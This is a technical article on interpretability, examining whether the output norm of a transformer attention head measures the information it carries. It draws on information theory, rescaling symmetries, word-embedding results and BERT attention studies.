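# Attention-head output norm as a measure of the information a head carries

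## What an attention head writes, and what its norm is said to show

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At each position in a text, the head combines information from other positions into a vector and adds it to the model's running state. The length of that vector is the head's output norm. Researchers often treat this norm as a sign of how much information the head moved, or of how much the head matters to the model's predictions. The norm is useful for choosing which heads to examine, because a mid-sized model has about a thousand of them and the norm takes very little computation. Whether it is a good measure of information or importance depends on what a head computes.

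### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and sometimes more than ten thousand in a large one. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so after any layer the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and the layers use it to pass their results to one another. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit,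 for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

Each layer contains a feed-forward block and an attention block, which is made of several heads working in parallel. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, as does layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each block. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, points out. The exception is hybrid models, in which state-space layers replace some of the attention layers and also carry information along the text. Suppose a text mentions a dog and, ten tokens later, has the word "it". If the stream at "it" depends on the mention of the dog, some head created that dependence, perhaps by way of other heads.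 It is therefore natural to describe heads in terms of information.

### One head, step by step

At position $i$, an attention head uses the residual stream at $i$ and at each source position $j$. In a model that predicts the next token, the source positions are $i$ and all earlier positions.

The head first computes its attention weights. One learned matrix maps the stream at $i$ to a query, and another maps the stream at each source $j$ to a key. Each source's score is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by the square root of their dimension. A softmax over these scores gives the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and always sum to 1, so some sources receive weight even when none is relevant.

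A third matrix, $W_V$, makes a value vector $v_j$ from each source. This is what the source would pass on if the head attended there. Value vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. The head multiplies each one by its attention weight and adds them up:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, expands $z_i$ to the full width of the residual stream. The model sums the expanded vectors from all the heads in the block and adds the total to the stream at position $i$.

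In the original description of the transformer, the last step is instead to join the heads' short vectors end to end and multiply the result by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two procedures give the same answer, because the big matrix can be cut into slices, one for each head. This equivalence allows us to speak of a single head's output at full width.

Once the attention weights are fixed, every remaining step is linear, which means that it makes no difference whether the head mixes the vectors first and projects them afterwards or the other way round. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the whole output as one weighted sum:

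$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at source $j$ as the head reads it, $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models include, and $f(x_j)$ is the source's transformed vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, multiply $W_V$ and $W_O$ into a single matrix, the OV (output-value) matrix. Once the queries and keys have determined where the head reads, this matrix determines what it writes from there.

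### Three norms, and two places to measure them

The norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers use it in three ways. The first is to measure one source's contribution to one position, $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. This length is called the weighted value norm, and it equals the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector. The second is to measure the head's whole output at one position, $h_i$, which gives the output norm proper. The third is to average the output norm over all the positions in a text, or over many texts, which gives a single score for the head.

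Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a source whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on a source whose transformed vector has length 5. The first source gets nine times the attention weight of the second, but its contribution has length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the second's has length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The length of the head's output depends on both these weighted value norms and the angle between the two vectors. With the same norms, the output has length √(0.09² + 0.5²), or about 0.51, if the vectors are orthogonal, and 0.41 if they point in opposite directions.

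Two large contributions can cancel completely. If a head puts weight 0.5 on each of two opposite vectors of length 5, each source contributes a vector of length 2.5, but the head's output has norm zero.

Averaging the norm over positions also hides where a head writes. A head that writes a vector of length 10 at one position in a hundred, and nothing elsewhere, has the same average as a head that writes a vector of length 0.1 everywhere. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 14 language models for heads that do nothing. They computed both the average over positions and the norm at the last position alone, because the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is taken from that position.

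One can measure the norm before the output projection, as the length of the short vector $z_i$, or after it, as the length of the full-width vector $h_i$. In TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, *ActivationCache.py* uses the names "z" and "result" for these two vectors. For a single source, one can likewise measure the length of either the value vector or the transformed vector.

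The norms before and after the projection can differ because the projection stretches some directions and shrinks others. The norm before the projection also isn't determined by what the model computes. Doubling every number in $W_V$ (and in $b_V$, if there is one) and halving every number in $W_O$ doubles that norm, but doesn't change the norm after the projection or the model's outputs on any text. This makes the norm after the projection seem better for comparing heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prefer the norm before it because the projection carries every head into a shared space, where the contributions of two heads can cancel. Such cancellation does happen, but neither norm of a single head measures it.

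Measuring output norm before the projection and measuring it after were about equally good at finding heads to remove in the three models tested. Heads were ranked by average output norm relative to the other heads in their layer, and as many as possible were switched off while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. Measuring before the projection allowed 8.60% of heads to be removed on average, and measuring after it allowed 8.29%. In individual models the two figures differed by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, with the earlier measurement allowing more removals in two models and the later one in the third. These similar percentages do not show that the two measurements pick out the same heads.

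### The claim and its forms

Much early work on transformers treated attention weights as a record of which tokens a model was using. Kobayashi and colleagues objected that a source's contribution depends on both its weight and its transformed vector. In their illustration, as in the worked example above, a source with a large weight contributes almost nothing because its transformed vector has almost no length. They proposed using the weighted value norm instead, measured after the output projection and with the value bias included. As an account of the head's output, this is simple arithmetic, because longer vectors generally count for more in a sum.

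Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their results in terms of information. They found that heads in BERT, an older language model from Google, give large weights to separator tokens whose transformed vectors are short, and they interpreted this as the heads collecting little information. They write that the size of the transformed vector plays a considerable role in controlling "the amount of information obtained from the specific tokens". They measured the vector's length and give no separate definition of information. Perhaps they meant only contribution to the sum, but the claim is much stronger if a reader takes "information" in its usual sense.

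Elhage and colleagues adopted the method a year later, with credit, and call the results value-weighted attention patterns. An attention pattern is the grid of weights from every receiving position to every source position. They multiply each weight by the length of the source's value vector, taken before the output projection, and say the result shows "how big a vector is moved from each position". They find this useful because heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches what they respond to. Those tokens have small value vectors, so the scaled weights are small where the raw weights would mislead.

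That wording is more careful, and it is accurate about the value vectors. It describes their size and the direction in which they move, but not their content. The same paper, however, describes moving information as the fundamental action of attention heads. Neither statement supports inferring that a head moved a lot of information because it moved a large vector, though a reader who combines the two could easily make that inference.

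Sandoval-Segura and colleagues make the claim about whole heads. Their "key assumption" is that a head with a small output contributes minimally to the residual stream, and that researchers can set its output to zero with little or no loss of accuracy. This version of the claim concerns the effect on the model's answers rather than bits of information, and they tested it by switching heads off. Even if every head with a small output were dispensable, heads with large outputs would not necessarily be valuable.

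*VISIT* (2023) uses the norm to study competition between heads. It ranks the heads in each attention block by the norm of their output after the projection, reads each head's vector as a set of vocabulary tokens, and compares that set with the set for the whole block. Only the few heads with the largest norms share tokens with the block. The paper proposes that the block works as a gate, in which some dominant heads determine what meaning reaches the residual stream. Part of this is nearly guaranteed, because the longest vectors in a sum tend to determine its direction. The more informative result is that the dominant heads also gradually gain influence over the model's final prediction.

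Researchers still use this measure. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define a head's "contribution value" in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* as its average output norm before the projection, though they test its causal contribution separately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built the norm into a tool it uses to study heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe the tool in *HeadVis* (May 2026) and apply it to heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

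For each head, HeadVis prepares a plot meant to show whether the head does one job or several. It takes the pairs of receiving and source tokens "with highest attention output norm", collects the head's query, key and output vectors at those pairs, and runs a principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most. The output vector for a pair is the source token's residual stream passed through the OV matrix and scaled by the attention weight, so its norm is a weighted value norm taken after the projection, although HeadVis calls it an output norm. The plots for one early-layer head fell into three clusters: links between the two halves of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776"; links between the pieces of long words; and links from each line break to an earlier one. The plots for another head, which helps the model select an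 answer in multiple-choice questions among other things, showed one continuous cloud.

The norm is used in this procedure only to choose which examples a researcher sees. It need not measure information for that purpose, as long as a head's largest writes are a sensible place to start. Luger and colleagues treat the plots only as a source of hypotheses, and the tool's main display of example texts sorts by attention weight instead of norm. However, if a head has a second function that it performs by writing short vectors, pairs from that function may never appear in the plot. Luger and colleagues would like to find a behaviour hidden in the low activations of many heads, each of which looks easy to interpret from its large activations alone, but they have no confirmed case yet.

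An example from Luger and colleagues also complicates the idea that a head obtains information "from a token". In a text about a trip to Zambia, a middle-layer head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written features related to Zambia into the residual stream at "a", and the middle-layer head was responding to that addition. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. After the first layer, a source position holds more than its own token, so a contribution with a large norm may have little to do with the word at that position.

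### Size, carried information and influence

These claims conflate three questions: how large the output is, how much information it carries about the input, and how much it changes the prediction. Each question needs a different measurement, and the measurements take very different amounts of compute.

The norm of a head's output is easy to measure. A researcher runs the model once on a text, saves the output vector of every head at every position, and computes the vectors' lengths. The results describe that model on that text, and getting them requires no theory of what the vectors mean.

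Carried information is how much the head output tells about the input, in the statistical sense of mutual information. Let $X$ be some property of the input, for instance which word stands at the source position, and let $h$ be the head output. Then

$$I(X;h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ beforehand, in bits, and $H(X \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen $h$. If two words are equally likely at the source and the output always reveals which one it was, the output carries one bit about the word. This holds whether the two possible outputs have length 0.01 or length 100.

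Mutual information is defined over a distribution of inputs, so it can't be measured from a single run. Researchers need many texts, a choice of property $X$, and an estimate of how the outputs are distributed in a space of 64 or more dimensions. Because that distribution is hard to estimate, they often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict $X$ from the output instead. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the output contains information about $X$, but a failure could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to find it.

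Influence is how much the prediction, or the loss (the standard measure of prediction error), changes when the head output changes. One way to assess it is to write the logits as a sum with a separate term for each head, as Ferrando and colleagues do. This is possible because the stream is additive and the logits are a linear function of its final value, if the last normalisation step is set aside. A head's term is its output multiplied by the final matrix, which gives the head's direct contribution to each token's score. This contribution depends on the output's direction as well as its length, so a long output at right angles to the direction for a given token adds nothing to that token's score.

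The other way is to intervene. In ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the model again to see what changes. *The Hook System*, a page of TransformerLens' documentation, shows how to zero a head with a function of a few lines that acts on the vector before the output projection. It also shows activation patching, which swaps in a vector recorded on a different prompt. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing each head alone takes 144 further runs over the data, whereas one run gives all 144 norms. The choice of replacement can also change the result, since each replacement gives a different baseline for how the model behaves without the head.

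A head's direct contribution to the logits can differ from the effect of ablating it. Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads in small two-layer models. These second-layer heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. To locate that token, they rely entirely on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the residual stream. Much of the first-layer head's effect on the prediction therefore passes through the attention weights of other heads. Ablation captures this indirect effect, which the head's own term in the logit sum omits.

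## What the length of a vector can say about information

The output norm is much easier to measure than the information a head carries, but it gives only an upper bound on that information. If something blurs a head's output by a fixed amount, an output that is short compared with the blur can't carry many bits, while a long output may carry many bits, one bit, or none.

### The constant part and the part that varies

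Run a model over many inputs and let $\mu$ be the average of a head's output $h$. The mean squared norm then splits exactly into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|h-\mu\|^2$$

The term $\|\mu\|^2$ is the squared length of the average output. The other term is the total variance, the average squared distance between the output and its mean.

Only the variance can carry information. Anyone who knows $\mu$ can convert between $h$ and $h-\mu$ without seeing the input, so both carry the same information about it. *CS3236 Lecture Notes #5* (Scarlett, 2023) gives the general rule that applying an invertible function to either of two variables leaves their mutual information unchanged. If the variance is zero, the head writes the same vector for every input, so observing that vector reveals nothing about the input.

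A head that always writes the same vector of length 10 has a mean squared norm of 100, all of it from its mean, and carries 0 bits. A head that writes +1 or −1 along a fixed direction with equal probability, depending on some feature of the text, has a mean squared norm of 1, all of it from variance, and carries 1 bit. Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, calculates the same 0 bits for a certain event and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Ranking the two heads by norm puts the one that carries no information ahead by a factor of ten. The second head's information is in the sign of its output, which has length 1 on every input, so a researcher who recorded only the lengths would see no variation.

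A head's output must vary to carry information, but the amount of variance doesn't determine the amount of information. A head that writes either +1000 or −1000 carries one bit, the same as if it wrote +1 or −1. The variance may also be unrelated to the property a researcher cares about. For example, the output of a head that responds only to position in the text may vary a great deal while carrying almost no information about which words are there.

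Most published scores average the norm itself and not its square, which changes the picture slightly. If $m$ is the average output norm, then

$$\|\mu\|^2 \;\le\; m^2 \;\le\; \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|h-\mu\|^2$$

A large constant part therefore guarantees a high score. The average also understates heads that write rarely. Two heads in the previous section had the same average norm of 0.1, but the one that writes at only one position in a hundred has a mean squared norm a hundred times greater than the other's. The bounds below depend on the mean squared norm.

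The split also explains why the two kinds of ablation can disagree. Zero ablation removes both the constant part and the variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A constant vector carries no information, but later layers may have come to rely on it during training, much as they rely on a bias term. A head can therefore look important under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation. A later section describes real heads with large constant outputs.

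### How noise limits the bits

Without noise, a tiny variation can carry as much information as a large one. Length begins to matter when noise hides small differences. The standard model assumes that whatever reads the output receives $Y = h + Z$, where $Z$ is Gaussian noise independent of $h$. Engineers call this a Gaussian channel and call the mean squared length of $h$ the signal's power.

Consider a single direction, with signal variance $V$ and noise variance $N$. Once someone knows $h$, the only remaining uncertainty about $Y$ comes from the noise, so the information that gets through is a difference of two entropies:

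$$I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Z)$$

The noise has entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e N)$. Because signal and noise are independent, $Y$ has variance $V+N$, and no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than the Gaussian. So $H(Y)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e (V+N))$, and subtracting gives

$$I(h;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{N}\right)$$

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) contains this result in the form that engineers use, with the power $P$ in place of the variance. The two forms agree when the signal has mean zero. Otherwise, as Scarlett's proof shows, the variance equals the power minus the squared mean, so any power that goes into a constant output conveys no information. The bound also covers any property $X$ of the input, because $Y$ can't contain more information about $X$ than it contains about $h$.

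Because the cap is logarithmic, it grows slowly once the signal is much stronger than the noise. When the signal variance is 15 times the noise variance, the cap is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits. Doubling the length of every output raises the ratio to 60 and the cap to 2.97 bits, a gain of less than one bit. When the signal is far weaker than the noise, the cap grows almost in proportion to the signal variance. The squared norm is therefore a better guide to capacity among heads that can carry very little in each direction than among heads that can carry a lot.

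A head can write in many directions, and each direction adds its own term to the cap on the information the head carries. Xie's *Lecture 19* models this as several independent channels that share a fixed total power. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the head's output has a total variance of 15. If all of that variance lies along one direction, the cap is 2 bits. If it is spread evenly over 15 directions, each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a cap of half a bit, for a total of 7.5 bits. Spread evenly over 64 directions, the same variance would allow 9.7 bits. The root-mean-square norm is about 3.9 in all three cases.

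However many directions there are, the total never exceeds

$$\frac{\log_2 e}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2}{N} \approx 0.72\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2}{N}\ \text{bits}$$

which is 10.8 bits in this example. This inequality is the soundest version of the claim that norm reflects information, since it needs nothing but the mean squared norm and the noise level. A head whose mean squared norm is a hundredth of the noise variance in each direction can carry at most 0.007 bits per position. That supports the practice of treating very short outputs as uninformative, provided that the noise is real and its level is known.

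There is no matching lower bound on the information. Xie's *Lecture 18* gives the simplest way to use a Gaussian channel, which is to send $+\sqrt{P}$ for one message and $-\sqrt{P}$ for the other. With a power a million times the noise, the cap in one direction is about 10 bits, but this scheme still sends only one bit. To reach the cap, a signal has to follow a Gaussian distribution, as the noise does, and there is no reason to expect that of a head that detects, say, whether a quotation mark is still open.

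The formula also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. *Information Theory with Applications, Math6397* (Ortiz, 2014) records a theorem that Gaussian noise is the worst kind for a given variance, so more bits may get through with other kinds. Shannon bounds the difference in terms of the noise's entropy. It is at most about a quarter of a bit per direction for noise spread evenly over an interval, but it can be far greater for other noise. Suppose the noise is always exactly +1 or −1 and the signal is +0.01 or −0.01. The four possible sums are all different, so a reader can recover the signal perfectly and receive a full bit, while the Gaussian formula would allow less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

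### What could count as noise

A trained language model is deterministic apart from small hardware effects, so the same text always gives the same head outputs. With no noise, a Gaussian channel has infinite capacity, and the bound places no limit on the information a head can carry. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) prove that in ordinary layered networks with smoothly increasing activation functions, a layer's output carries infinitely many bits about a continuous input. They also prove that if the input is discrete, as text is, the output carries all the information in the input for almost any setting of the weights, because two different inputs practically never give exactly the same numbers. The same reasoning applies to an attention head wherever no two texts produce identical outputs. On that strict definition, nearly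 every head carries the same amount of information, so neither norm nor any other measure could rank them.

A useful measure of information requires deciding which differences are too small to count. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both during and after training, and check that the network still works. Their handwritten-digit classifiers made about 50 errors without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 51 at 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5. The information carried is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters of outputs that remain distinguishable. Under this definition, length does matter, since moving the clusters apart makes them easier to distinguish. However, the noise level is chosen partly for convenience. Goldfeld and colleagues would ideally use the level that gives the best performance, but they sometimes add more noise so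 that the estimate needs fewer samples.

Many earlier studies instead sorted each neuron's output into bins and estimated the mutual information from the binned values. The estimate then depends on the bin width. For a dataset of 4,096 inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues show that it settles at 12 bits, the entropy of the dataset, when the bins are narrow enough, and drifts up and down during training when they are wide. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of such studies, notes that the estimate falls almost to zero once a bin is wider than the gaps between clusters. These estimates measure how the outputs are arranged in space. That is useful to know and closer to what a norm measures, but it isn't the mutual information of the actual network.

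Computers store numbers with finite precision, which looks like a more natural limit on information. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses this to compute exact mutual information in networks with coarsely rounded activations. The information in a vector can't exceed its number of entries times the logarithm of the number of values each entry can take. For a value vector with 64 entries and 256 possible values per entry, the limit is 512 bits, which is far too high to constrain anything a head is likely to do. Language models also normally use floating-point numbers, which round in proportion to their size, so doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change how much information it holds. Length matters only when the model adds the vector to a much larger one, because rounding can then erase small entries. For example, in a format that keeps eight significant binary digits, 200 plus 0.3 is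 still 200.

Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, is another possible source of noise. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) studies it as an alternative to additive noise. Because dropout multiplies activations rather than adding to them, doubling an output's length also doubles the disturbance. Under this kind of noise, the length of a head's outputs therefore doesn't affect how much information they carry.

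Perhaps the most relevant source of noise is the rest of the residual stream. A later layer that uses one head's output has to separate it from everything that other heads and feed-forward blocks have written at the same position. Those other contributions depend on the same text, so they aren't independent of the signal, and their variance differs across directions. A later layer may be able to read even a short vector clearly if the head writes it in a direction that no other component uses.

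The choice of noise level can reverse a ranking. Suppose head A has variance 15 in one direction and head B has variance 1 in each of eight directions. Against noise of variance 1, the cap is 2 bits for A and 4 bits for B. Against noise of variance 100, it is 0.10 bits for A and 0.06 bits for B. A has the larger norm in both cases, so the norm ranks the heads correctly only at the higher noise level.

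### Rescaling a head without changing the model

For the norm before the output projection there is a further difficulty, which doesn't depend on noise. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, writes out the general form of the doubling trick described in the previous section. For any positive number $c$, replace

$$W_V \to c\,W_V, \qquad b_V \to c\,b_V, \qquad W_O \to \tfrac{1}{c}\,W_O$$

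The head output $z$ before the projection becomes $c$ times as long, but the head adds the same vector to the residual stream. Because $c$ can be chosen separately for each head, rescaling can produce any ranking of a model's heads by average pre-projection norm without changing the model's predictions, as long as no head has an average norm of zero.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that, beyond a single factor, any invertible matrix can go between the value and output matrices as long as its inverse goes in as well. This can change how one head's outputs rank by length. Suppose a head with two-dimensional value vectors produces $(1, 0)$ on one text and $(0, 2)$ on another. Multiplying the first entry by 10 and compensating in $W_O$ changes the lengths from 1 and 2 to 10 and 2, so the first output becomes the longer one.

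These changes don't affect the information a head carries about the input, because the old $z$ and the new one determine each other. The norm can take any positive value under the same changes, so it can't measure that information. Entropy has the same defect. Scarlett shows that multiplying a continuous variable by $c$ adds $\log_2 c$ to its entropy. Doubling a 64-dimensional head output would therefore add 64 bits to its entropy without changing the information it carries about the input. Shannon had already noted that taking the difference of two entropies fixes this, because the dependence on coordinates cancels. It cancels only if the noise is rescaled along with the signal. The number of bits therefore depends on $c$ if noise of fixed size is added before the projection, but not if the noise is added in the residual stream.

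This affects measures in current use, including the contribution value that Liu and colleagues compute and the score that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prefer, both of which are pre-projection norms. The test that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues actually run is unaffected, because setting $z$ to zero also sets the projected output to zero, whatever the value of $c$. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which examines how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, multiplies attention weights by the lengths of value vectors to find out whether attending to a position "actually confers information". This compares positions within one head, so a single factor $c$ cancels, but the effect of stretching some directions more than others does not.

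How much this matters in practice depends on the scales that training produces. Kim studied a different kind of score, based on the gradients of the parameters, but the experiments show how a score that depends on scale can mislead. In one sentence-sentiment classifier, Kim deliberately rescaled the queries and keys, which left every prediction unchanged but altered the gradient ranking. The two rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. In eight public models as released, however, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices lay between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary training seems to leave these models fairly close to balance. That fits with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that norms before and after the projection did about equally well. But some compression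 methods deliberately shift scale from one matrix to the next, and a pre-projection norm taken after such a step may reflect the compression as much as the head.

### The result for word embeddings

Researchers have proved that squared length approximates an amount of information in one setting, word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that older language software assigned to words. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) studies the skip-gram method with negative sampling. This method learns two vectors for each word $w$, a word vector $u_w$ and a context vector $v_w$, by training to distinguish words that occur near $w$ from words drawn at random.

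Their measure of information is the information gain of a word: how far the distribution of its neighbours, $p(\cdot\mid w)$, differs from the distribution of words in the corpus as a whole, $p(\cdot)$. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'\mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')}$$

Seeing "the" barely changes which words one expects nearby, so its information gain is 0.04. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, changes those expectations drastically and has a gain of 10.31. Averaged over the corpus, the information gain equals the mutual information between a word and its neighbour.

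The derivation starts from a perfectly trained model, which satisfies

$$p(w'\mid w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{\langle u_w,\, v_{w'}\rangle}$$

where $q$ is the distribution that supplies the random words and $\nu$ is the number of them per real neighbour. Distributions of this form belong to an exponential family, a class in which a vector, here $u_w$, fixes the whole distribution. When two members of the family lie close together, the divergence between them is approximately half the squared distance between their vectors, provided that each direction gets the right weight. The weights come from $G$, the covariance matrix of the context vectors. If some vector $u_0$ reproduces the overall word frequencies, then

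$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (u_w - u_0)^\top G\,(u_w - u_0)$$

Training doesn't produce $u_0$, so Oyama and colleagues substitute the average word vector $\bar u$, and argue that this is accurate when the vectors have many entries that behave like independent random numbers. Writing $\tilde u_w = G^{1/2}(u_w - \bar u)$ gives the result:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx \|\tilde u_w\|^2$$

The length in this formula, $\|\tilde u_w\|$, is measured from the average vector instead of zero, and it weights a direction heavily only if moving along it changes the predicted neighbours. Unlike the plain length of the embedding, $\|u_w\|$, it stays the same when every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the context vectors are corrected to match.

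Oyama and colleagues tested the theory on a corpus of 17 million tokens. If it were exact, plotting $\|\tilde u_w\|^2$ against $2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)$ would give a line of slope 1. The measured slope was 1.384 with the average vector as the reference point, and 0.909 with the average of "the", "of" and "and" instead. More surprisingly, the plain squared norm accounted for 83% of the variation in information gain among the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times. The theory doesn't guarantee this, so it must depend on the vectors that training tends to find.

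Word frequency could have produced some of the agreement, because rare words have unreliable neighbour counts that inflate their information gain. The paper estimates this inflation, for instance by shuffling the corpus, and subtracts it. With the correction, the squared norm's score for distinguishing proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.656 to 0.842, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 2.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the linear relation appeared after 100 passes over the data but not after 10.

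The same argument applies to the softmax at the end of a language model. Oyama and colleagues checked this on 2,000 sentences with four models. The share of variation in information gain that the squared norm explained was:

| Model | Without weighting directions | With the weighting the theory requires |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
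| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Oyama and colleagues conclude that an approximate linear relation between the two quantities appears to hold overall. They also report cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98, but any two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. The shares of variation explained, given in the table, are a harder test, and most are low. The norm as the theory defines it explains almost none of the variation in BERT and less than half in the best case.

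The theorem applies even less directly to head outputs. A language model's final vector determines the next-token probabilities by itself, so the softmax fixes both the reference point $u_0$ and the weights $G$ for the directions. A head's output is one term among hundreds in a sum, and most heads affect the prediction only after layer normalisation and further layers have transformed that sum. A head comes with no counterpart of $u_0$, and a counterpart of $G$ would have to describe how sensitive the final prediction is to each direction at that point in the model, which leads to the gradient formula for influence in a later section. In any case, information gain in this theorem measures how far a vector shifts a prediction, not how much it reveals of the source text, so it is closer to influence than to carried information.

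*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites both the attention study by Kobayashi and colleagues and work on word embeddings as evidence that less informative words have shorter vectors. The two observations may well be related, but the proof covers only word embeddings.

### What the claim has to assume

Comparing heads' norms would be a reasonable way to compare their capacity for information if four assumptions held. Even then, the comparison would be between upper limits, for the reasons given above.

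The length of a head's output can measure information only if zero is the right reference point. Suppose a head writes the same vector of length 10 at 99 of every 100 positions and writes nothing at the remaining one, where the text contains a negation. By the usual formula, $-\log_2 p$, the missing output carries 6.6 bits and each ordinary output carries 0.014, although the missing output has length zero. If we measure from the head's average output instead, the missing output is 9.9 away and each ordinary output is 0.1 away, so the more informative event gets the larger value.

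If a head's average output isn't zero, the variation around that average must at least be much larger than the average itself, so that it makes little difference whether length is measured from zero or from the average. A researcher can check this without estimating information, by saving the head's outputs over many texts and computing what share of the mean squared norm is variance. A share that is low but similar in all heads would leave their ranking by norm intact. The ranking becomes unreliable when some heads write mostly a constant and others don't.

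The noise also has to be equal in all directions. A head with variance 9 along a direction where the noise variance is also 9 can carry half a bit, while a head with variance 1 where the noise variance is 1/15 can carry 2 bits with a third of the norm. Even with equal noise, two heads with the same norm can differ in how much information they can carry if one uses a single direction and the other uses fifteen.

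Finally, the heads have to share one scale. Before the output projection they don't, because each head's scale is arbitrary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide by the average norm of the layer, but this doesn't fix the problem, since the factor $c$ can differ between heads in the same layer. After the projection, the heads of one layer add their vectors to the same stream at the same point, so their lengths are directly comparable. The size of the stream changes between layers, however, so a vector of a given length may be a large addition in an early layer and a negligible one in a late layer.

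## Attention weights, output norms and heads that do nothing

The attention weight and the weighted value norm differ most for a few tokens, such as separators and the first token of a text, which receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing to the head's output. Researchers usually conclude that a head collects little information from these tokens, but most of their evidence concerns the size of the contribution or its effect on predictions. An experiment on translation comes closer to testing the conclusion, because it compares the norm with human judgements of which words correspond.

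### Weights and norms in BERT

BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage of text, and many heads give it large weights. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a no-operation, or no-op, which a head performs when the text contains nothing it responds to. They also found that changing these weights made no difference to BERT's predictions of hidden words. But the weights alone couldn't explain how a head could attend strongly to a token and get no information from it.

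Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT-base, using the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as Clark and colleagues. Each sequence had a classification token at the start, then two consecutive paragraphs with a separator after each. The sequences averaged 122 tokens.

The norm adds information to the attention weight only if the lengths of a head's transformed vectors vary. The coefficient of variation of these lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 across heads, so lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's mean. Most of this variation came from the heads' own matrices, since their input vectors had a coefficient of only 0.12. The weights vary much more. They average about 0.008 in a sequence of 122 tokens and can approach 1, so for most tokens the weight still largely determines the size of the contribution.

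Special tokens and punctuation are different, because their lengths work against their weights. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two, which is −1 if the larger weight always goes with the shorter vector and 0 if there is no such tendency:

| Source token | Correlation of weight with vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
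| All other tokens | −0.06 |

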